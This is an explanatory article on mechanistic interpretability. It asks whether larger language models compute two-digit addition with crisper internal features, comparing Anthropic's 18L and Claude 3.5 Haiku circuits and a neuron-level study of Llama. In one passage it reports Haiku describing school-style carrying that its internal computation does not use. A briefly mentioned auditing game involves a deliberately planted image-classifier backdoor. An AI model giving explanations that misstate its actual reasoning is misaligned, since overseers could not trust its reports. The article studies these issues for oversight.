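# Does model size produce crisper internal algorithms? Evidence from arithmetic in language models

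## What would it mean for a larger model to compute more crisply?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody programs it to add, yet most models will continue "36+59=" with "95" in one pass through the network, without writing out any working. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe, in terms a person can follow, how a network gets from the prompt to the answer. Addition has become one of their standard test cases.

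A small model and a large one may both correctly answer 95 to an addition problem but compute it differently. In the small model, a component that registers "the sum is 95" might respond to any sum from 90 to 100, and the right answer might win only because several such imprecise components overlap there. The matching component in the large model might respond only to 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reported roughly this sort of difference between two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model (18L from here on) and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Both add with similar families of components, but those of 18L are less precise. Whether size generally produces such a difference depends partly on what "crisp" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

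### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words, fragments of words or symbols). Many models give every small whole number its own token, so "36+59=" becomes four tokens. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, does this for numbers up to 1,000. For each token position, the network keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. The layers run in order, and each one reads from the stream and adds its result back into it.

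A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and activates if the sum is high enough. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and predicts the token with the highest score.

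To complete "36+59=", the model has to produce 95 at the last position. Before the first layer, the vector at "=" contains no information about 36 or 59, so attention has to bring in both numbers and the MLPs have to add them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that in Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) copy information to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and late layers then raise the score of the correct answer.

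The weights in all these sums are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. "Size" normally means the number of parameters, which is about eight billion for Llama3-8B. A larger model can have more layers, longer vectors or more neurons per layer, and there is no reason to assume that these help addition equally. For example, more layers allow more steps in sequence, while longer vectors leave more room to keep different pieces of information separate.

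Only a small part of the network matters for any one task. Nikankin and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal set of connected components that performs the computations a task requires, and they find it by activation patching. One of their examples goes like this. Run the model on "21+17=" and store the activity of every component. Then run it on "226−68=", where the answer is 158, and halfway through replace the activity of a single component with what it was in the other run. If 158 loses probability and 38 gains it, that component carries something the answer depends on. With $P$ for the probabilities before the replacement and $P^*$ for those after it, the effect is

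$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

Suppose that patching an MLP halves the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.45 and triples that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The two terms are then 2 and 1, so $E$ is 1.5. Patching a component that plays no part in the calculation changes neither probability, so its score is 0. A component's activity can track the sum without any later layer using it, so an intervention is needed to tell whether one does.

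Neurons would be the obvious components to label, and sometimes they serve. Many of them, however, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the model has dimensions, where a feature is a direction or learned unit that responds to one describable property of the input or promotes one property of the output. Two features fit into a two-dimensional vector at right angles, and reading one off picks up nothing from the other. Three have to sit at 120 degrees, and full activity on any one of them then registers as minus a half on each of the other two. A network can tolerate this interference as long as the features seldom occur together, but it is one way for a component to become blurred. It is also a reason to expect larger models to be sharper, since they have more directions to spare. (They also have more features to store,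 so the argument is not watertight.)

To get units that each stand for one thing, Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which substitute for a model's MLPs and reproduce their outputs from a small number of active features. The features in their comparison of 18L with Haiku belong to these transcoders, so a blurred feature can be a fault of the transcoder rather than the model.

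### The operand plot

Addition allows an unusually complete picture of what a feature does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, describes running the model on the prompt "calc: a+b=" for every a and b from 0 to 99 and recording how active the feature is at the "=" in each of the 10,000 prompts. An operand plot shows these activations on a square, with a along one side and b along the other.

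A feature that responds to the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, because all the pairs that add up to 95, for example, lie on a line from (0, 95) to (95, 0). The stripe is one cell wide if the feature responds only to an exact sum, and much wider if it responds to any sum around 92. A feature for sums that end in 5 produces thin parallel stripes spaced ten apart.

A grid of separate dots means that the feature depends only on the last digits of the two inputs. For example, a feature that responds when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 is active at 100 evenly spaced points, (6, 9), (16, 9), (6, 19) and so on, and inactive everywhere else.

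A single block, say a from 30 to 40 and b from 55 to 65, means that the feature responds to the rough size of both inputs. This only narrows the sum to somewhere between 85 (30+55) and 105 (40+65). Haiku combines rough-size features with last-digit features to get 95.

Ameisen and colleagues took the idea of operand plots from Nikankin and colleagues, who had drawn them for single neurons in open models. One neuron in Llama3-8B is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. An operand plot completely describes a feature's activity on the 10,000 problems, without sampling or guessing from examples. It also lets us measure blur by counting cells. A feature labeled "the sum is 95" should be active on exactly 96 cells. If it is equally active for every sum from 93 to 97, it covers 480 cells, and its label is right for a fifth of them.

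### Four meanings of "crisp"

That count measures precision, meaning how narrowly a component responds to the inputs its description names. Ameisen and colleagues found 18L lacking in precision, and from here on "crisp" mainly means precise. Precision depends on the description, so the broad band that is a poor detector of 95 may be a good detector of "low nineties".

One might also call a computation crisp if it relies on few components, a property we can call economy. Measuring economy requires a rule for deciding when a set of components, or circuit, is enough. Nikankin and colleagues use a common rule. They replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic prompts, then check how much of the correct answer's score remains. A model is more economical if it needs fewer intact components to preserve that score.

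Generality is a property of the whole method. A general method handles problems that weren't in training because it uses something that is true of all of them. For example, the column addition that children learn works for numbers of any length.

Legibility, or how easily people can describe what they find, depends as much on the observer and the tools as on the network. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from samples of ordinary text, they mistook a feature for "one number ends in 6, the other in 9" for one that represents sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in those texts. They corrected the label using the operand plot, but the feature was equally precise throughout.

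A network that adds using a perfect lookup table would be precise and legible but have no general method. It could have 10,000 units, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, where the unit for (36, 59) responds to that pair alone and promotes 95. Each unit's operand plot would be a single lit cell, which is as precise as possible and easy to interpret. But if the unit for (36, 59) were deleted, the network couldn't use the other 9,999 sums to recover the answer, and no unit would respond to 136+59. Whether the network is economical depends on how one counts, because only one unit is active on any given problem but all 10,000 have to be stored. Column addition needs only 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

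A general method can also have imprecise parts. Two marked rods laid end to end will add any two lengths by the same principle, but if the marks are thick, the reading may be off by one or two. A network that represented numbers as noisy positions along a line would be similarly general and imprecise. So if a larger model has sharper features than a smaller one, it has not necessarily moved from memorising to using an algorithm, because it could still be using a memorised table, represented more precisely.

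The same distinction applies to a result about generality outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese through Haiku and a smaller model. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active on both versions of a paragraph by the number active on either. Haiku's features overlapped more, most noticeably for pairs of languages that don't share an alphabet. This suggests that the larger model reuses more of its features across languages, but the comparison doesn't measure how narrowly any one shared feature responds to its concept.

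### Olah's expectation

The idea that concepts inside models sharpen as the models improve is older than this work on arithmetic. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, attributed it to Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-authored *Circuit Tracing*. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah commented on it that it was a pretty accurate account of his views.

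Olah describes a curve of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression, for example. Somewhat stronger models are much messier. Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only partly track the real thing. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisp and they become easier to interpret again. As evidence, he cited two image classifiers, having found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Around human-level performance, he expected models to become harder to interpret once more, as they move on to abstractions that are still crisp but alien to people. In the comments he described these abstractions as extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them, though doing so takes more and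 more effort.

In the terms defined above, Olah predicts that legibility will fall in the last stretch of the curve while precision stays high. He predicts lower precision in the confused middle, and 18L's blurrier addition features seem to fit that. But his curve is drawn against model strength rather than size. In his original example, InceptionV1 has crisper concepts than AlexNet and classifies images more accurately, with far fewer parameters.

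Olah later wrote, in a reply to the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. He still saw some pattern behind it. Among models that recognise handwritten digits, the one with no hidden layer is easy to understand, the one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier than that. He called these observations unsystematic and offered several rival explanations. Weak models may indeed lack capacity, or they may overfit their training data, which could make their features odd. Stronger models may have less superposition, or the whole pattern may be peculiar to vision models. For language models, he thought superposition was the main factor.

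In the exchange that prompted the same post, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the confused middle exists for language. He said that tiny image models were very hard to interpret, but tiny transformers were fairly easy, and one-layer transformers were easier than large ones. The post goes on to reconcile the curve with these observations by placing tiny transformers on its first peak and today's large models still in the valley. But a curve that fits both findings equally well does not predict much.

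In a review under Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan raises the more basic objection that even if image classifiers appear to use near-human concepts, it is hard to reason about those concepts with confidence when nobody can explain how the network builds them. A simple concept can also be hard to recover. People find their own concepts easy, but neuroscientists still cannot identify them from the brain's wiring.

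Direct measurements of the trend disagree. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human judgements to score nine vision models and found no effect of scale. This counts against the expectation in the domain it came from, though strictly the result is about legibility rather than crispness. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the opposite, that larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly. But the company was assessing its own kind of model, which is built to be interpretable, so the result doesn't settle what happens in ordinary language models.

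### What depends on the answer

The practical interest is in checking strong models before people rely on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that he hopes researchers will understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic says it does this work because it allows people to check whether a model is aligned with human values. Hubinger reports Olah's view that inspection gives developers a second chance, since they can throw out a model that has learned the wrong thing and train another. Olah's team practised on an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a colleague has to identify the change from the network's internals without looking at its errors.

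Each kind of crispness would help such an auditor. The auditor could trust the label on a precise component, because the component would not also respond to many things nobody had checked. Economy would leave less to read. Generality would improve coverage, because if a model uses one method throughout, what the auditor learns from a few prompts carries over to the rest, whereas each entry in a lookup table needs its own check. If all of these improved with size, tools that struggle on today's models might work better on stronger ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

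Arithmetic is a good place to study this, mainly because the right answers are not in dispute. Anyone can list all 10,000 two-digit problems with their answers, so precision can be measured by counting cells in a grid of them. Nikankin and colleagues chose arithmetic because a model could solve it in very different ways, by learning a known algorithm, inventing a new one, or memorising enormous numbers of sums. For a feature related to refusing harmful requests, there is no list of all possible inputs and no agreed answer key. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even in addition, and wondered how much worse their labels must be for features like that.

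This same tidiness may make addition a special case. One researcher who joined the discussion of Olah's curve had found that a tiny model was very clean at modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, like hours on a clock), and guessed that discrete inputs such as numbers allow clean algorithms in a way that images do not. If so, small models can already be crisp at arithmetic, and making them larger would improve crispness less than it might in messier domains.

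## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku add two two-digit numbers?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path finds the last digit of the sum exactly, others estimate the sum's size, and these results combine near the end of the network to give 95. Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. traced these paths in a substitute model that is easier to interpret, then tested parts of the account by intervening on Haiku itself. Any claim about the precision of Haiku's features therefore depends on how well the substitute matches Haiku.

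### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

The substitute replaces Haiku's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature of the transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer. If it is active, it helps to reconstruct the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. (In a standard transcoder, as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a library for training the cross-layer kind, explains, a feature contributes only to the layer it reads from.) With $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ for the activities of the features there and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ for the reconstructed MLP output,

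$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The encoder $W_{enc}$ determines what a feature responds to, and the decoders $W_{dec}$ determine what it adds to each layer. JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and sets the rest to zero.

Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's reconstruction and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could activate all of its features slightly on every token, and none of them would have a clear meaning. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a fair amount of what the MLPs do.

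Explanations are shorter when features can write to many layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", standard transcoders for 18L produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. If the model does work through the chain, the shorter explanation leaves out real steps.

A model that runs on the transcoder alone is a fairly poor copy of the original. Even with the largest transcoder for 18L, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts, which left out the tokens that 18L found easy. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of every MLP output back in as an error term. They also copy over the original's attention patterns, which fix how much each token position reads from the others, and the factors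 by which the model rescales its vectors. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that one prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier ones.

An attribution graph is a map of those contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

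$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight between the two. Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to some later feature. It contributes 0.8. If a feature for "ends in 9" contributes another 0.7 and the later feature has a threshold of 1, the two together activate it, though neither could do so alone.

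The full graph is far too big to read, so the researchers prune it. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes can remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw each group as a single box. Their simplified diagram for 36+59 leaves out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. The graph also contains error terms, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and nobody can interpret them.

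### Following 36+59

The prompt is "calc: 36+59=". Haiku doesn't need the word "calc:", but 18L does much better with it, so Ameisen and colleagues included it to give both models the same problem.

At the two operands, early features pick out the last digit, the rough size and the number itself. The feature for "ends in 6" also responds to the word "six" and even to "June", the sixth month. At the "=" token, "add" features register a property of one operand, for example that the model has to add something ending in 9. Lookup-table features then respond to a particular combination of properties, one from each operand, and pass on the matching property of the sum. In simplified form, the main steps are these:

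| Path | At the operands | "Add" feature | Lookup-table feature | Sum feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | ends in 6; ends in 9 | add something ending in 9 | ends in 6 + ends in 9 | ends in 5 |
| Size | about 30; about 59 | add something near 57 | near 36 + near 60 | near 92 |

The labels in the size path are approximate, which is why 36 and 60 can lead to 92. Each label gives the rough middle of a patch on an operand plot, and the patches vary in width. Ameisen and colleagues split this path into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision one.

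The last digit and the estimate then jointly activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which in two-digit addition means 95 or 195. This feature and earlier ones all directly affect the output. For instance, the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 feeds the sum features and also directly raises the scores of all answers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the very last layers.

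Haiku doesn't need a separate carrying step to add this way. A person adding in columns has to notice that 6+9 goes over ten, or the tens digit comes out as 8. Haiku estimates the whole sum, so its estimate already includes the extra ten. But the estimate has to be fairly narrow. If it is centred on 92, then 95 is three away and the next candidate, 85, is seven away, so an estimate accurate only to within ten would not rule out either. Knowing only that the operands lie in 30–40 and 55–65 would be worse still, because three of the possible sums end in 5. Precision therefore affects the answer in this circuit. An imprecise size path can make it wrong by exactly ten, and an imprecise last-digit path can make it wrong by a few units.

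One prompt can't show whether Haiku handles other sums in the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between features, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. The weight between two features is the dot product of what the earlier one writes into the residual stream and what the later one reads from it. Most of these weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share one residual stream, and even features that never occur together can have a large weight between them. When the researchers kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 two-digit problems, most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, the one for 7 and 8, and so on, and the same arrangement recurs with different table entries.

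Ameisen and colleagues also found less tidy features. Some promote any number that starts with 9, or with 95. Another promotes "simple" numbers, by which they mean small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

### Why addition takes more than one step

Lookup-table features are useful because no single unit can detect "the sum is 5" by reading both operands directly, and there is a short proof of this.

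Attention brings information about both operands to the "=" position. Until some unit there has combined them, the input to any unit is a part that depends on $a$, plus a part that depends on $b$, plus a constant:

$$f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

The unit is active when $f$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Now take two problems, $x+y$ and $z+w$, and swap their second operands. The total input doesn't change, because the same four parts appear on both sides:

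$$f(x,y) + f(z,w) = f(x,w) + f(z,y)$$

If the unit is active on $x+y$ and on $z+w$, the left side is more than $2\theta$. The right side must then also be more than $2\theta$, so at least one of its terms is more than $\theta$. The unit is therefore also active on $x+w$ or on $z+y$. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A unit that detects a sum of 5 would have to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3. By the constraint, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which sum to 4 and 6. If its threshold is 9 and it receives an input of 10 on each problem that sums to 5, the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 must total 20. If training lowers the input for 1+3 to 8, the input for 2+4 rises to 12, and the unit responds to a sum of 6.

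The constraint does allow a lookup-table feature. A unit with a threshold of 1.5 can receive an input of 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9. It is active on 36+59 and 16+29. Swapping the second operands gives 36+29 and 16+59, on which it should be active anyway because the last digits are still 6 and 9. In the next step, a feature for "the sum ends in 5" can take input from ten such units, one for each pair of last digits whose sum ends in 5, and become active whenever any of them is.

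Lindsey and colleagues describe the actual feature as responding to 6 and 9 in either order. This is slightly puzzling, because a unit that receives the operands separately and is active on both 6+9 and 9+6 must also be active on 6+6 or 9+9. A feature that responds only to 6+9 and 9+6 would need an earlier processing step.

The proof shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but that step doesn't have to be a lookup table. One unit can detect that a sum is at least 5 and another that it is at least 6, since each only has to compare the sum with a threshold. A third unit that subtracts the second unit's output from the first's is then active only when the sum is exactly 5. Haiku's lookup-table features are therefore an empirical finding, not a consequence of the proof. Small and large transformers both need an intermediate step, so finding one in both would be little evidence about the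 effect of size.

### Interfering with the circuit

Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram by reversing the sign of the activity of each group of features, one group at a time, and recording the effects on the later groups and on Haiku's answer.

Reversing the "ends in 6" feature at the first operand weakened the whole last-digit path, including the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95, but left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. The 9 in the tens place fits the surviving estimate. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the final 8, but the same reasoning doesn't explain the result for the other operand. With "ends in 9" reversed, Haiku answered 91, whereas adding the remaining 6 to itself would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. Both results do support the separation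 of the two paths, since the last digit changed each time and the tens digit did not.

The opposite test gave a consistent result. Reversing the rough-size features of either operand weakened the size path and the features that depend on it, but did not affect the last-digit path.

When the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 were reversed, Haiku spread its probability over a range of about 5 instead of settling on one answer. Reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider band, which may come from the estimate of about 92. The first result gives some idea of how precise the size estimate is. If the rest of the circuit can place the sum within about five numbers without a working last-digit table, the last digit is enough to settle the answer. This reading needs some caution because the features for 6 and 9 normally raise the scores of answers ending in 5, and reversing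 them would lower those scores rather than just remove the boost.

### The same feature in other texts

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was active, and many had no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical observations. The earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so it would probably end at minute 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by a nearly constant amount from row to row.

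Citations of journal articles also came up fairly often. In one, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. For volume 36, the sum is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again adds a number ending in 9 to one ending in 6. The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features from the plain arithmetic graphs, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

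The feature has a causal role here too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the lookup-table feature for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted the year as 1998 instead of 1995. Suppressing the feature has only a weak direct effect on the output, but it also weakens the later sum features enough to change the prediction.

Sometimes a sum is only a step towards the answer. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, so it must add 4 and 5 without outputting 9. According to the graph, the features for 4+5 do push Haiku to output 9, but they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication, provided that features representing the type of expression are active too. These expression features favour the multiplication route over outputting 9. Lindsey and colleagues consider the graph suggestive of a general strategy for reusing circuits, though it is only one example.

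Haiku has memorised the table of one-digit additions, as most people have, but it reuses each entry across many problems. The entry for 6 and 9, which covers both orders, is used in 200 of the 10,000 two-digit problems and in an unknown number of tables and bibliographies. This method is much more general than storing each sum separately, though that doesn't show that it works for numbers of any length. The graphs also don't show how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition and which two numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave that to future work.

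### Haiku's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the attribution graph shows a different one. To check whether the change of prompt explained the mismatch, the researchers computed a new graph for the addition question as worded in the conversation, and they found the same kinds of features.

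Haiku's explanation is partly right. It has a feature that connects 6 and 9 with a final 5, which could fairly be described as adding the ones, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do them separately, without that guidance. To find out whether a model's method is general or precise, researchers therefore need to examine its internal computation rather than rely on its explanation.

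A transformer can learn something closer to the school method. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes two four-layer models trained on two-digit addition, one of which was also trained to use as few attention connections as possible. In that sparse model, each digit of the answer first attends to the digits to be added, and the next layer attends to the carry only if there is one. The ordinary model also gets the right answers, but its attention is spread widely over the input. Both models read each number digit by digit, whereas the input features in Haiku's graph represent whole two-digit numbers, so the input format may explain some of the difference from Haiku. Between the two four-layer models, the tidier algorithm came from the pressure to be sparse, not from extra layers.

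### How far to trust the graph

Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original run and keep them fixed, so the attribution graph shows information moving from "36" to "=" but not why the "=" position reads from "36". For some prompts, this omits everything of interest. When Haiku is asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it picks the right letter. The graph attributes the choice mainly to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how Haiku identified that option.

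Fixing attention patterns is less of a problem for addition, since most of the computation happens after attention has moved the numbers into place, but where the heads attend still matters. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. At the last token, one attention head attends almost only to the second number. Removing the head causes a large drop in accuracy, and patching its activity back in restores accuracy. A method with fixed attention patterns would not explain why this head attends to the second number.

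The interventions also have weaknesses. Setting a feature to zero often changes little, so the researchers usually have to set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. To turn on an inactive feature, they often have to set it well above its usual range. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, and that the rest still works when a feature is set to zero.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also guaranteed. With attention fixed, reversing one feature has to change the features it feeds directly by roughly the amount in the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Only the effects further along test the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the answer of 98. They also tried several ranges of layers for their interventions and generally used the one with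 the largest effect, which somewhat exaggerates the results.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check. They made the same small change in the real model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer on, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles). The agreement worsened with every further layer, gradually for the direction of the effect and drastically for its size. The detailed results are for 18L, and the largest transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. These results support single links in the addition circuit better than they support the whole route from operand to answer.

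The most important limitation for judging precision is the size of the transcoder, because a transcoder with more features tends to divide a concept more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise uses the addition circuit, with its separate lookup-table features, as an example of how finely transcoders can divide a computation. A narrow shape on an operand plot can therefore result from a large transcoder as well as from a precise model.

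### Looking for the circuit in raw neurons

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the Haiku study because the model's weights are not public. They can apply similar methods to other models, as Goodfire attempted in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Lin (2025) points to open-source cross-layer transcoders in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

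*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most useful follow-up on addition, traces circuits directly in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder. Arora and colleagues argue that this is more faithful because neurons are parts of the real model and leave no unexplained error. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in the base version of the same model accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, which counters the usual objection that it takes too many neurons to describe anything. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features clearly better than neurons on their own measures, but they compared the two in 18L and selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues used a better estimate of how much each neuron affects the output.

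In the addition study, the researchers searched for neurons that separate sums with a given property from all other sums. They scored each neuron by the probability that it ranks a random sum with the property above a random sum without it. An uninformative neuron scores 0.5. A score near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the neuron then consistently ranks sums with the property lower. For sums ending in 2, 5 and 7, the best neurons score above 0.99. As a control, the researchers looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. They found one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, which both make sense because these properties depend only on the last digit in base ten. For divisors that share no factor with ten, such as 3 and 7, every neuron scored close to 0.5.

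Arora and colleagues also found many neurons for the tens digit, but these are noisier, and none scores further from chance than 0.97. They suggest that such neurons may be estimating the whole sum, as the size path in Haiku does. So Llama, an open model with no connection to Anthropic, shows the same division between an exact last digit and a rough magnitude. These searches cover only properties of the sum, so they don't test whether Llama computes it with lookup-table features.

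Some of these neurons also seem to work outside arithmetic. One that marks sums with a 6 in the tens place has an automatically generated description that mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was the American president for most of the 1960s. Other neurons' descriptions mention years or page ranges. This is similar to the feature that Haiku uses for journal citations, but the only evidence for these neurons is their descriptions.

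The neuron results also help distinguish imprecision in the model from imprecision introduced by the transcoder, since a noisy tens-digit neuron is noisy in the model itself. Even so, the model could hold a precise estimate in superposition, spread over many neurons that each look imprecise on their own.

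## What differs when a smaller model adds the same numbers?

*Circuit Tracing* compares 18L with Haiku in one figure and two sentences of an appendix. The figure shows addition features from the two models side by side. Ameisen and colleagues report similar families of features in both models, but say those in 18L are less precise. On the same prompts, 18L's top prediction is right 98.6% of the time, against 100% for Haiku, a difference they say "possibly reflects this imprecision". They give no numerical measure of precision, so readers have to judge it by eye.

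The paper's main text agrees with the appendix. Ameisen and colleagues present Haiku's circuit rather than 18L's because its patterns are clearer and show the same structure. So 18L, too, seems to combine lookup tables for last digits with estimates of size, and nothing suggests that Haiku uses a different method. But "similar families" is a loose description, because the researchers assigned features to families by hand, and two models could have the same families but differ in how much each contributes to the answer.

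A figure also has room for only a few features, and the appendix gives no rule for choosing the examples. In 18L alone, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit additions, and Anthropic has published an interactive viewer for the connections among them. The typical 18L feature may well be blurrier than the typical Haiku feature, but nobody has published a score for the whole set that would confirm this.

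### How little blur it takes

If the 98.6% refers to all 10,000 two-digit problems, 18L gets about 140 of them wrong. A small loss of precision could cause these errors. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose a network knows for certain that the answer to 36+59 ends in 5. That leaves 85, 95, 105 and more distant candidates. The network also has an estimate of the sum's size, which is right on average but has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, and it picks the candidate nearest to the estimate. It goes wrong whenever the error is more than 5 in either direction, so with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

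$$P(\text{wrong}) = 2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{5}{s}\right)$$

| Standard deviation $s$ | Wrong answers | In 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.006% | about 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.09% | about 9 |
| 2.0 | 1.2% | about 124 |
| 2.03 | 1.4% | about 138 |
| 2.5 | 4.6% | about 455 |

Increasing $s$ from 1.5 to 2.0 multiplies the errors by about 14, so a difference in blur that is hard to see on an operand plot could produce the whole gap between the models. Accuracy is also a poor measure of precision when it is close to 100%. Networks with an $s$ of 1.25 and 0.5 would both score essentially 100%, although the second is far more precise.

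These figures depend on the assumption that the estimate is centred on the right answer. In Haiku's circuit for 36+59, the size feature has the label "near 92", which is only two away from 90, the halfway point between 85 and 95. An estimate centred on 92 would need an $s$ of about 0.9 to keep the error rate at 1.4%. (Haiku has other size features to draw on, so this says little about its real margin.)

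An imprecise size estimate could produce the observed gap, but so could other faults, and the wrong answers would help distinguish them. Errors of exactly ten would point to the size estimate, and errors of a few units to the last digit. 18L may also sometimes fail to treat the prompt as a sum, in which case its top prediction might not be a number. This is a real concern because 18L relies so much on the prefix "calc:". Ameisen and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, so the 140 or so errors could be any mixture of these, though anyone with access to 18L could sort them in an afternoon.

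### Two models that differ in more than size

Ameisen and colleagues describe 18L as small and give its number of layers, the first of which has no MLP. They don't give a parameter count for either model, so readers can't tell how much larger Haiku is or work out how much precision a given increase in size might add.

The two models also differ in training. 18L has only been pretrained, meaning it learned to predict ordinary text. Haiku is a commercial assistant and was also fine-tuned, meaning trained further on more selected material. If that material included worked sums, it could have sharpened Haiku's arithmetic even without the extra parameters. Haiku may also have seen more text in pretraining. Both differences would favour Haiku, and comparing one small model with one large one can't separate their effects from the effect of size.

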